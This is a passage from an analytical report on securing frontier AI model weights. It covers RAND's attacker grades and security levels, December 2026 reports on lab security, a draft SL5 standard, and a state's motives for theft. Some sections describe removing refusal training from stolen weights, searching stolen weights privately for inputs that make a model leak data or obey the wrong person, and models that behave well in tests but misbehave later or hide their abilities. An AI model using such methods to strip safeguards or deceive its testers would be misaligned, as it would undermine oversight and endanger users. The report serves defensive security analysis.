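| Bribing an insider | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
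| Getting into a network cut off from the internet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |

OC3 attackers get the top score for only two of the 38 methods, OC4 for nine and OC5 for 20. Criminals can already do much of what leads to a theft, such as deceiving or bribing staff and exploiting an unknown flaw. But if the company blocks one route, a well-funded state service can try many others, including some that no criminal gang would attempt.

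RAND identifies eight methods as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Its summary speaks of "about a dozen", and its table of scores contains nine. Five of the nine require people on the spot or inside the organisation: evading physical access controls, an armed break-in, a military takeover, getting an agent hired, and exerting leverage over the organisation. The remaining four are technical:

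- hiding a backdoor in a security product or standard;
- defeating tamper-resistant hardware;
- reading secrets from side channels, such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions;
- working out a model's weights by querying it.

Only one of these nine, the military takeover, remains beyond a standard state operation as well.

Most of the experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Criminals score as high as a standard state operation for bribery and extortion, but states have an advantage in slower work. An intelligence service can recruit a promising graduate, wait for an AI company to hire them and pay them for years before asking for anything. A gang that needs to turn a profit has little reason to do this.

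States also save money by reusing their tools. Analysts often judge a system's security by what an attack on it would cost, and RAND's example is $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that runs code through the Chrome browser. A criminal group might have to recover that sum from one victim. A state that used the exploit in ten operations would pay $50,000 for each, and it would already have much of the supporting infrastructure. But every operation risks exposing the flaw, which the maker can then repair, so a state might keep its best tools for the targets it values most.

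Researchers cannot count the software flaws that states keep secret, so RAND infers from publicly reported flaws that capable attackers probably hold several unreported ones in widely used software at any time. OpenSSL, which protects a large share of internet traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years.

Hacking tools can also leak from the states that build them. The NSA built EternalBlue, a tool for attacking Microsoft Windows, which leaked online in 2017. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used it to infect about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The NotPetya attack, which also used it, caused damage that RAND puts at more than $10 billion. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

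### From one step to a whole theft

Each score describes a single step by a single operation, so the scores understate what repeated attempts can achieve. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, which RAND would score as 1, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 64%, and it rises to about 90% after 45 attempts.

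Real attempts are seldom independent. A company that detects the first may change passwords, repair the flaw or warn its staff, which makes the second less likely to succeed. If all 20 attempts depend on the same flaw and the company has fixed it, all 20 will fail. The calculation suits attempts that differ, such as approaches to different employees or suppliers. It also suits attackers who can keep trying after a failure. A criminal who leaves traces risks arrest, while an officer whose government will not extradite them can usually try again.

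A theft also takes several steps, which lowers the chance of success. If an operation needs three steps that each have an 80% chance of success, and failure at any one ends it, the chance of completing all three is about 51%. A score of 5 for deceiving employees therefore does not mean that a state has more than an 80% chance of stealing a model. The scores also do not apply directly to a company with better defences than RAND's average technology firm. RAND published no overall probability that a given state would succeed against a given AI company, and one cannot be calculated from its scores.

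### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Their views of conventional hacking varied little, but they differed widely on physical access, suppliers, human agents and unusual routes into networks, and especially on side channels and large stocks of zero-days. These are mostly the areas with the largest gaps between RAND's scores for states and criminals. It is hard to dispute that states can do more, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the whole-number scores suggest.

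The scores also don't show how much the experts disagreed. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers. RAND discarded claims that known cases contradicted, then combined the rest into what it calls a "center of mass". A score of 3 could mean that experts generally agreed, or that some thought an attack easy and others thought it almost impossible.

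The uncertainty is mainly due to secrecy. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that states can do more than public cases show. This is plausible, since hackers often stay hidden for years, but outsiders cannot check it. The experts could know only about attacks that someone had discovered or that their own side had carried out.

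The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven methods as open to very rapid change, among them deceiving employees, cracking passwords and exploiting flaws in AI software. It also made an exception for companies facing their own country's intelligence services, which may be able to act openly on home soil. Those companies would have a much harder time than the scores imply. A Chinese developer would face this problem with Chinese agencies, and an American developer could face it with American ones.

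### Five levels of defence

RAND matched each grade of attacker with a security level (SL). The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2.

- **SL1** should stop amateurs. It consists of ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates, a second proof of identity at login and limits on who can open sensitive files.
- **SL2** should stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The company keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, logs every sensitive action and hires outsiders to test its defences.
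- **SL3** should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Few people can reach the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. The company monitors them and has two independent layers of security.
- **SL4** should stop most standard operations by leading states. Because software may contain flaws that only the attacker knows, the most important protections must be in hardware. The level requires four independent layers.
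- **SL5** "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except for copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, behind eight independent layers.

RAND says that security levels SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but that a company could only plausibly claim this for SL5, the highest level. In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developing and installing the missing protections might take about five years.

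One of the more important measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. A model's answers are small compared with its weights, which can fill terabytes. If the system's only outbound connection carried one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy two terabytes, even using the connection's full capacity. Compressing the weights weakens this protection because it leaves less data to move. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others said they would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

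The experts agreed more about confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read it. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology promising but not ready for full use. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not secure the weights unless it limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a strict limit was unnecessary or impractical.

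Experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some believed that SL3 was enough against any attacker, and others that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The claim that a company needs SL5 to keep out the strongest states is therefore a reasonable compromise between these opinions and has not been tested.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the rating is right, both companies could stop many criminals but could not count on stopping even a standard operation by a leading state.

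The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that they were "not even fully at" SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). Neuberger was one of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 study.

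These ratings need some caution. Anyone can use RAND's scale, so a rating may not come from RAND itself. RAND intended the levels as a rough guide rather than a formal standard, and warned that judging which level a real company meets is difficult and "even controversial". A single rating also doesn't show whether a company's defences are uneven. A company might have some of SL4's hardware protections but still keep a poorly guarded copy of its weights that an attacker could steal.

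Anthropic's own statements are better evidence of its weaknesses, because a company has little reason to exaggerate them. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques. Since OC3 includes insiders, this is consistent with a rating at or just below SL3. Anthropic also said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level, but it is less able to judge other companies' security than its own.

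In response to the newspaper's report, Anthropic said that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment and called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security, while OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek news site Protothema. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and imposed strict limits on the computers its developers use. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, which relays these details, notes that the report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

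The ratings appeared two days after the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. US officials added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. A thief would gain more from a model capable of such discoveries than from an older chatbot, so security that was adequate for earlier models may no longer be enough.

### A draft standard for SL5

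RAND described what SL5 should achieve, but companies need detailed specifications to build it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft dated March 2026 and released in May, sets out requirements that companies would have to plan for years ahead. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consults security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. The group wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so, but does not ask them to operate at that level all the time.

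The draft starts with a private network that has no outside connection. The weights would be kept inside it in smaller "enclaves", each confined to a single building, where machines run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if every other protection failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks.

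Such an arrangement could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate, for example, that some types of training might need only one exchange a day, by disk. They have not settled whether encrypted long-distance lines could ever be secure enough against a state to replace the disks.

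The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding to stop signals leaking out and double doors that admit one person at a time. Suitable chips are harder to arrange, because they would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the host computer or tampered with the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the host's processor to protect the weights, and commercial chips are generally not designed to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to negotiate with chip makers well before they need the chips.

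Thiergart and colleagues think that companies may need the government's help most in vetting their employees. A private employer cannot consult intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has worked for a foreign service. Their draft has five tiers of checks and monitoring, with two people present for the most sensitive work, and they call this the strongest private approximation of a government security clearance. They leave open whether it is strong enough. If it is not, companies might need classified contracts, access to government information or new legal powers.

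An isolated network cannot serve customers over the internet. The Task Force is thinking mainly of a developer close to fully automating AI research, whose most valuable models would be used inside the company. Models used by the public would remain more exposed. RAND found in 2024 that no company using standard products could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and recommended developing a hardware module that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, reported that experts still considered a tamper-proof module of this type one of the field's ten most important priorities.

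### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A company that secured its weights perfectly could still lose the methods it used to create them. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to these methods, which it calls algorithmic insights and which include model designs, training recipes and techniques for running models more cheaply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identified 44 ways to steal them, in the same nine categories as before. Twenty experts contributed, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely.

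A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but an insight may be in code, meeting notes and dozens of people's heads at once. Some important insights fit into a few sentences, and a limit on outgoing data does not stop an engineer from explaining one over dinner. Six of the 44 methods are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing out information in conversation and recruiting former employees. The experts worried most about human contact, and thought even amateurs could exploit weaknesses such as exposed passwords.

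The scores in the two RAND studies look alike but measure different things. In the 2024 study, a score stood for a range of probabilities. In the later study, each expert judged whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would usually succeed. The finding that insights are harder to contain than weights rests mainly on the physical differences between them and does not depend on comparing the scores.

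Insights are valuable because they let a developer do more with the same chips. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, stolen insights take chips, data and engineers to turn into a model. A company may therefore decide to protect the two at different levels, though it cannot separate them completely because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

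### The cost in research speed

The lower security levels slow work only slightly, because most of their measures are good practice anyway. From level 3 upwards, the measures start to restrict how people work. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect researchers to face isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Restrictions to protect weights can focus on the few systems that hold them, while those to protect insights affect almost everyone who does research.

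OpenAI has already faced this problem on a smaller scale. While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* recounts that some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with, and that one person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the system but continued to divide up information. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* reported that the company had also tightened controls on sensitive information and begun vetting staff more closely.

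Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much SL4 or SL5 would slow research. RAND's experts gave very different answers about the measures that most affect productivity and collaboration, and no frontier developer is known to have worked under the full set. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks gives a rough idea of how long one round of security improvements can hold up work, but it was meant to let the company catch up on security, and permanent restrictions could slow work more or less than that.

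The main argument for involving governments is that a company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its competitors, while the harm from a theft could reach far beyond its shareholders. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the field's top priority. The report also proposes that governments share classified warnings with AI companies and help pay for protections that make no commercial sense for one firm. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has called for a national programme to make SL5 possible (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

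*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 agenda, has three authors who work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The agenda discloses that its proposals could enlarge Irregular's market. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, when the company was called Pattern Labs. Independent reviewers who had seen the disclosure checked the agenda for bias at RAND's request.

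The publications also draw on a small group of experts. Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, advised both RAND's 2024 study and the SL5 Task Force. So did Vijay Bolina, a former head of security at Google DeepMind who also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Their views are valuable because they know the companies' defences from the inside, but this overlap means that agreement between the publications is not independent confirmation.

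## What a government would gain, and not gain, from stolen weights

A government that could steal a frontier model might still decide against it. Chinese companies publish strong models that anyone can download, and a theft could fail, provoke retaliation or yield a model that is soon out of date. No public document shows a government weighing these drawbacks against the benefits. Most arguments about whether theft would be worthwhile come from American researchers and commentators who want AI companies to improve their security. They describe what a calculating government might want rather than what any government has decided.

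### Use without a provider

A government that uses a foreign model over the internet depends on the company that runs it and on that company's government. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that government users in allied countries also lost access, without warning or contractual remedy. America's allies, as well as its rivals, therefore have reason to want a model that nobody else can switch off.

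A provider can also see what its customers send. A spy agency's questions may themselves be secret, and it could not safely upload stolen emails to a company in the country it stole them from. According to Mint, US officials have long believed that China holds more stolen personal data than people could ever examine, including more than 20 million personnel files on American government workers and their families. China denies those thefts. With a model on its own machines, an agency could search such a collection without anyone outside knowing, and could use the model on a military network with no outside connection.

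A thief would also escape most of the developer's safeguards. Filters and monitoring are separate programs on the provider's computers, so they do not come with the weights. The model's tendency to refuse some requests is stored in the weights, but engineers can weaken or remove it by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training.

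An open-weight model offers the same privacy and freedom from safeguards without the risk of a theft. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models. These benefits can justify a theft only if the stolen model does something useful that the best downloadable model cannot.

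### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most estimates put Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight models, six to nine months behind the American frontier. *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Covino, gives seven to eight months. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said six to nine months. But Stanford University's AI Index, cited in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality.

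The answer depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, and British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Running code of the attacker's choice through a flaw in V8, a browser component (41 tasks) | 0 | 20 on average |
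| Average progress through a simulated company network (32 steps) | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A thief who removed the safeguards would have a model like this, which ordinary customers do not get. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what theft could add to a state's hacking, although the V8 tasks all concern one piece of software and the network was weakly defended.

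A seven-month-old model may be almost as useful as the newest one for reading intercepted messages or writing routine programs. The newest model could be much better at finding security flaws that nobody else knows about, until others catch up.

### Unreleased and restricted models

The usual estimates of the lead over open-weight models compare released models. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, as Rosen and Covino note, and sometimes never release them. A thief who took an internal model would gain that lead plus the months before the model's public release, minus the time needed to copy it and get it running.

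Suppose that open-weight models are seven months behind closed ones and that a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. A thief who copied the model on the first day would be ten months ahead of open-weight models. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda. At the average rate at which APT1 stole data from its largest known victim, copying that much would take about 2.4 months, so the thief would lose about a quarter of the lead before being able to use the model.

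Some models in use are open only to selected customers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. It said in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. A thief might therefore get most of Mythos's abilities by stealing Fable's weights and removing the safeguards.

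AI companies also keep versions of their models that would save a thief this work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds, including "helpful-only" models without built-in refusals, which staff use for testing, and models with extra training in a dangerous skill. A thief would have to choose carefully, because some models are trained to cheat or hide their abilities so that researchers can study these behaviors. The essay recommends protecting a company's riskiest internal models better than its leading public model.

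### Faster research at home

The Cipher Brief's article argues that a stolen model could speed up China's own AI research. It could write code, propose experiments and generate training data for the next Chinese model. Engineers could also use the stolen model to train smaller ones that run on fewer chips.

Researchers could learn the model's design from stolen weights, including the number of layers and how they connect. But the weights would be of limited help in building a successor, because a thief would have to steal most of the training methods separately.

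The stolen model would have to do useful work, and its value would depend on how much it speeds up that work and for how long. If it doubled the pace of a laboratory's research for six months, the laboratory would do a year's work and gain six months. If it raised the pace by 10% over the same period, the gain would be about 18 days. Chips would also limit the speedup. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that the model cannot make faster, even instant help with everything else would only double the pace.

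Chinese laboratories will probably reach that ceiling early. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The American developer would also be using the same model on more chips. A theft could therefore more easily keep China from falling further behind than put it ahead.

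### Finding the weak points of a rival's model

Rosen and Covino warn that unauthorised access could let an adversary exploit weaknesses in AI systems already in use. An attacker who has only API access must send each attempt to the provider, which may notice the pattern and close the account. With the weights, the attacker can make millions of attempts in private. They can also calculate how each small change to an input alters the answer, which makes it much easier to find text that leads the model to leak data, overlook an intrusion or obey the wrong person. They could then try the same text on the system in use.

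Open-weight models do not remove this reason for theft, because downloading Kimi K3 reveals little about how an American model fails. A government has the most to gain if its rival's armed forces or spy agencies rely on the model it steals. The developer can still undermine the thief's findings by retraining the model or adding filters that the thief has never seen.

A government could also use a stolen model to learn what its rival's best systems can do. The United States has this motive too. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that Chinese developers may well have private models that are "really, really good". Rosen and Covino recommend that American intelligence agencies make tracking rivals' models and research a top priority. They do not propose stealing weights, but stolen weights would give the agencies much of the information they would be looking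 for.

Stolen weights could also be a security risk to the government that steals them. Researchers have built models that behave well in tests and misbehave later, and The Cipher Brief's article warns that China could sabotage American models this way. An American developer or agency could also leave a tampered model for Chinese hackers to find. An army would have to test a stolen model for a long time before trusting it with anything important, and could never be sure that it had found every hidden flaw.

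### Discoveries kept inside the companies

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The NSA's warning of 2 December referred to these discoveries. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a single program would not remove them. The companies did not publish their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or the names of the affected systems.

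In July, Anthropic published two earlier attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so a spy had nothing to gain by stealing them. The unpublished results are more valuable because the affected cryptography is in use and few people know how to attack it.

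They would also remain valuable after everyone has switched to safer encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). New encryption protects new messages, but not those a foreign agency recorded years ago. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards, which use different mathematics, in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will probably take longer.

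A government that wanted only these findings would not need terabytes of weights, because a mathematical attack may fit in a few pages. The unreleased models would be more useful to a government that hoped to find further weaknesses, but it would need to know what to ask and have enough computing power for a long search.

A state could also learn of cryptographic weaknesses without stealing weights. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries independently, and a third laboratory may do the same. The NSA reportedly asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but they appear to be continuing it, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, a state with good mathematicians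 and a strong model of its own might not need to risk theft.

### How many chips mass surveillance would take

Suppose a government wants a model to read every message sent and received by 10 million people, at 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 English words) per person per day. A token is a short piece of text. The model would have to process 50 billion tokens a day, or about 579,000 a second.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that its V4.1 Flash model reads 26,030 tokens a second on one fully loaded Huawei Ascend 950DT chip, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026). This figure excludes repeated text that the system has already processed and stored, so it suits this estimate, in which most messages are new. A larger model would be slower, so the last column assumes one-tenth of that speed.

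| People | Tokens a day | Tokens a second | Chips at DeepSeek's speed | Chips at one-tenth of that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50 billion | 579,000 | 23 | 223 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 trillion | 81 million | 3,100 | 31,000 |

These figures are minimums because they use DeepSeek's own speeds and assume that the work is spread evenly over the day. A government that wanted to read every message as soon as it was sent would need spare chips for busy hours. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives a writing speed of about 6,800 tokens a second per chip. At that speed, writing a daily note of 100 tokens on each of 1.4 billion people would take only about 240 more chips.

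A large model also needs a minimum number of chips to hold its weights. Nvidia's instructions for Kimi K3 specify 16 of its newer chips or 32 older ones. According to Hyperstack, a cloud company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more because the model runs more efficiently when many chips can exchange data quickly. The smallest sensible installation might therefore have more chips than it needs to read the text of a population of 10 million, but for a country of China's size, the amount of text determines how many chips are needed.

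Either number is small for a state. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates Huawei has roughly 105,000 chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia. Even 31,000 chips would be less than a third of that, though the comparison is rough because the site uses an older, slower type.

The cost of hardware would matter more to criminals than to a government. Featherless AI mentions $740,000 of hardware for running Kimi K3, though it sells online access to the model and so has an interest in making ownership look expensive. That sum is about three-quarters of the budget RAND allows for an operation by a criminal syndicate. A gang could rent chips instead, but the chips' owner might notice what it was running. Most gangs would do better with an open-weight model, and a gang that did steal frontier weights would probably find it easier to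 sell them or demand a ransom than to run them.

Video takes far more computing power than text. China has an estimated 600 to 700 million surveillance cameras. At 250 tokens a picture, a model processing one picture a minute from 650 million of them would have to handle 2.7 billion tokens a second. This would take about 104,000 chips at DeepSeek's speed for text. Cheaper, specialised programs can pick out faces and number plates, so a government would have little reason to run every picture through a frontier model.

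A government has less reason to steal a model for mass surveillance because an open-weight model can already read messages cheaply. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes. If a system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, a country of 1.4 billion would get 1.4 million false alarms daily, far more than the police could investigate. But a government could have an open-weight model read every message and pass only the most suspicious 1% to a stronger model. If the stronger model ran at one-tenth of DeepSeek's speed, this second check would take about 310 chips. This calculation shows only that the number of chips needed would not prevent such surveillance. Evidence of how states have actually used AI for surveillance comes from separate reports.

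### China's shortage of chips

Other uses would compete for the same chips. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts China's computing power in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 1 million of them in foreign data centres that Chinese companies use remotely. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million by estimating how much work the country's AI systems do. It attributed 45,000 of the chips in constant use to government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems combined. The author was least confident in this number because military use leaves almost no public trace.

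China cannot easily make up the shortage. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations was more pessimistic in an earlier analysis. It estimated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. The two estimates imply incompatible starting points for Huawei, but both put it far behind Nvidia.

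A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule would probably not stop anyone from running stolen weights, since a thief who put them in a foreign company's data centre would give up the secrecy that made them attractive. But by making foreign computing power harder to get, it could push Chinese companies to bring home work they now do abroad, which would make chips inside China scarcer.

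The chip shortage also makes stolen weights more valuable, because theft skips training, the step that needs the most chips. Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them. The Ascend 950DT has only 17% of the peak computing power of Nvidia's GB200, which matters most in training. It has half the GB200's memory speed, which matters most in generating answers, and DeepSeek generates answers on it at about 30% of the GB200's speed, according to TecnoAndroid. A country with weak chips would therefore gain more from a finished model than from the means to train one.

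A government that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it for millions of users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's real advantage was its total computing power, which decides how widely a country can use AI. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found that DeepSeek has models but cannot buy the computing power it needs. Another model would not fix that shortage. But a shortage of chips would hardly affect a spy agency that wanted only a few hundred for secret work.

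Running an American model on Chinese chips would also take some engineering. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, and that anyone may copy and adapt it. This makes the work easier, but engineers would still have to adapt the software to a stolen model with an unfamiliar design.

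### Ageing and discovery

Former US officials quoted by Mint in 2023 thought that stolen AI technology could be obsolete within six months. Progress has since sped up. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI abilities on test tasks now double at least every four months. At that rate, a model stolen today would have a quarter of the frontier's ability on those tasks after eight months.

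A stolen model would work as well as before even after newer models overtook it, so one that can translate intercepted calls this year could still do so next year. Its hacking ability would lose value sooner, because defenders with newer models would find and repair many of the same flaws. But attacks carried out while it was still ahead could have lasting results, such as stolen files or a hidden way back into a network.

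If the victim discovers the theft, other AI companies will look for the same weakness in their own networks. A government that expected only one chance would therefore want to save it for an especially valuable model. Waiting is also risky, because companies are improving their defences.

Whether stealing a model is worthwhile depends heavily on the response if the theft is discovered. Suppose an operation costs $10 million, RAND's limit for a standard state operation, and has a one-in-five chance of success. Suppose also that it has an even chance of discovery, which would cost the state $100 million in lost access and sanctions. The expected cost is $60 million, so to break even, the model would have to be worth $300 million more than the best alternative. If discovery instead led to chip restrictions that cost the state $10 billion, that figure would rise to about $25 billion.

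Apart from RAND's budget limit, these numbers are invented, but China does have a lot to lose. The Institute for Progress expects about 65% of China's computing power in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. Whether Washington would respond so harshly is uncertain, since earlier thefts brought mostly indictments and limited sanctions. Gekker and colleagues recorded that the experts wanted a deterrence strategy, which suggests that the experts did not think the threatened penalty was clear enough.

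### The four routes compared

| Route | Ability | Secrecy | Freedom from safeguards | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Months behind the frontier | High on one's own machines | High after further training | Free files, plus chips | Falling behind in the hardest tasks |
| API access | That of released models, within the provider's limits | Low, because the provider sees the traffic | Low | Fees for use | Losing access without warning |
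| Distillation | Part of the original model's ability | Low while collecting answers, high afterwards | High | Many answers, plus training | The provider blocks the accounts |
| Theft of weights | The whole model, including unreleased ones | High if nobody discovers the theft | High after further training | Up to $10 million for a standard state operation and $1 billion for a top-priority one, plus chips | Failure, retaliation and lost access |

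A government can combine these routes, and the cheaper ones make theft less valuable. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress estimated that America's advantage in computing power would give it a lead of about 13 months if Chinese companies did not use distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that lead. But distillation does not work on an internal model that outsiders cannot query.

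### When theft would be worth it

Stealing a model makes most sense when it is well ahead of anything the government could download and the government has a use for it that would produce results within months. An unreleased model with exceptional hacking or cryptographic ability fits best. The government also needs enough chips, engineers who can get the model running quickly, and a good chance of avoiding detection or serious punishment. A model that a rival's military already uses could be worth stealing even if it is no better than what the government could download, because knowing its weaknesses would be useful for as long as it stayed in service.

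A government has little reason to steal model weights for ordinary office work, propaganda or reading a population's messages. Open-weight models can do these jobs, and the number of available chips limits this work more than model quality does.

The gains would differ by country. China has strong models of its own, so it would gain mainly from unreleased American ones, and it has the chips to run them. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no frontier developer, but they can download Kimi K3 for free, so a stolen model would be useful only if it were better. North Korea might still value a better hacking model because its hackers steal money for the state. The United States has the strongest models and legal power over the companies that make them, so it would steal the weights of Chinese models mainly to learn what those models can do and how they fail.

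## Records of AI use by states: surveillance and hacking

AI developers and security companies regularly publish accounts of state-linked users they have caught. These accounts show what people working for governments asked models to do, so they are better evidence of demand than arguments about what a state should want. But a developer usually sees only the requests and the answers, so it has to infer who sent the requests and what happened next.

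### What a language model adds to surveillance

Security agencies have long collected more than their staff can read. A keyword search can find a name in a million messages, but it misses slang and allusions, and someone still has to read the results. A language model can read every message, translate it, summarise it and link the people in it to other records.

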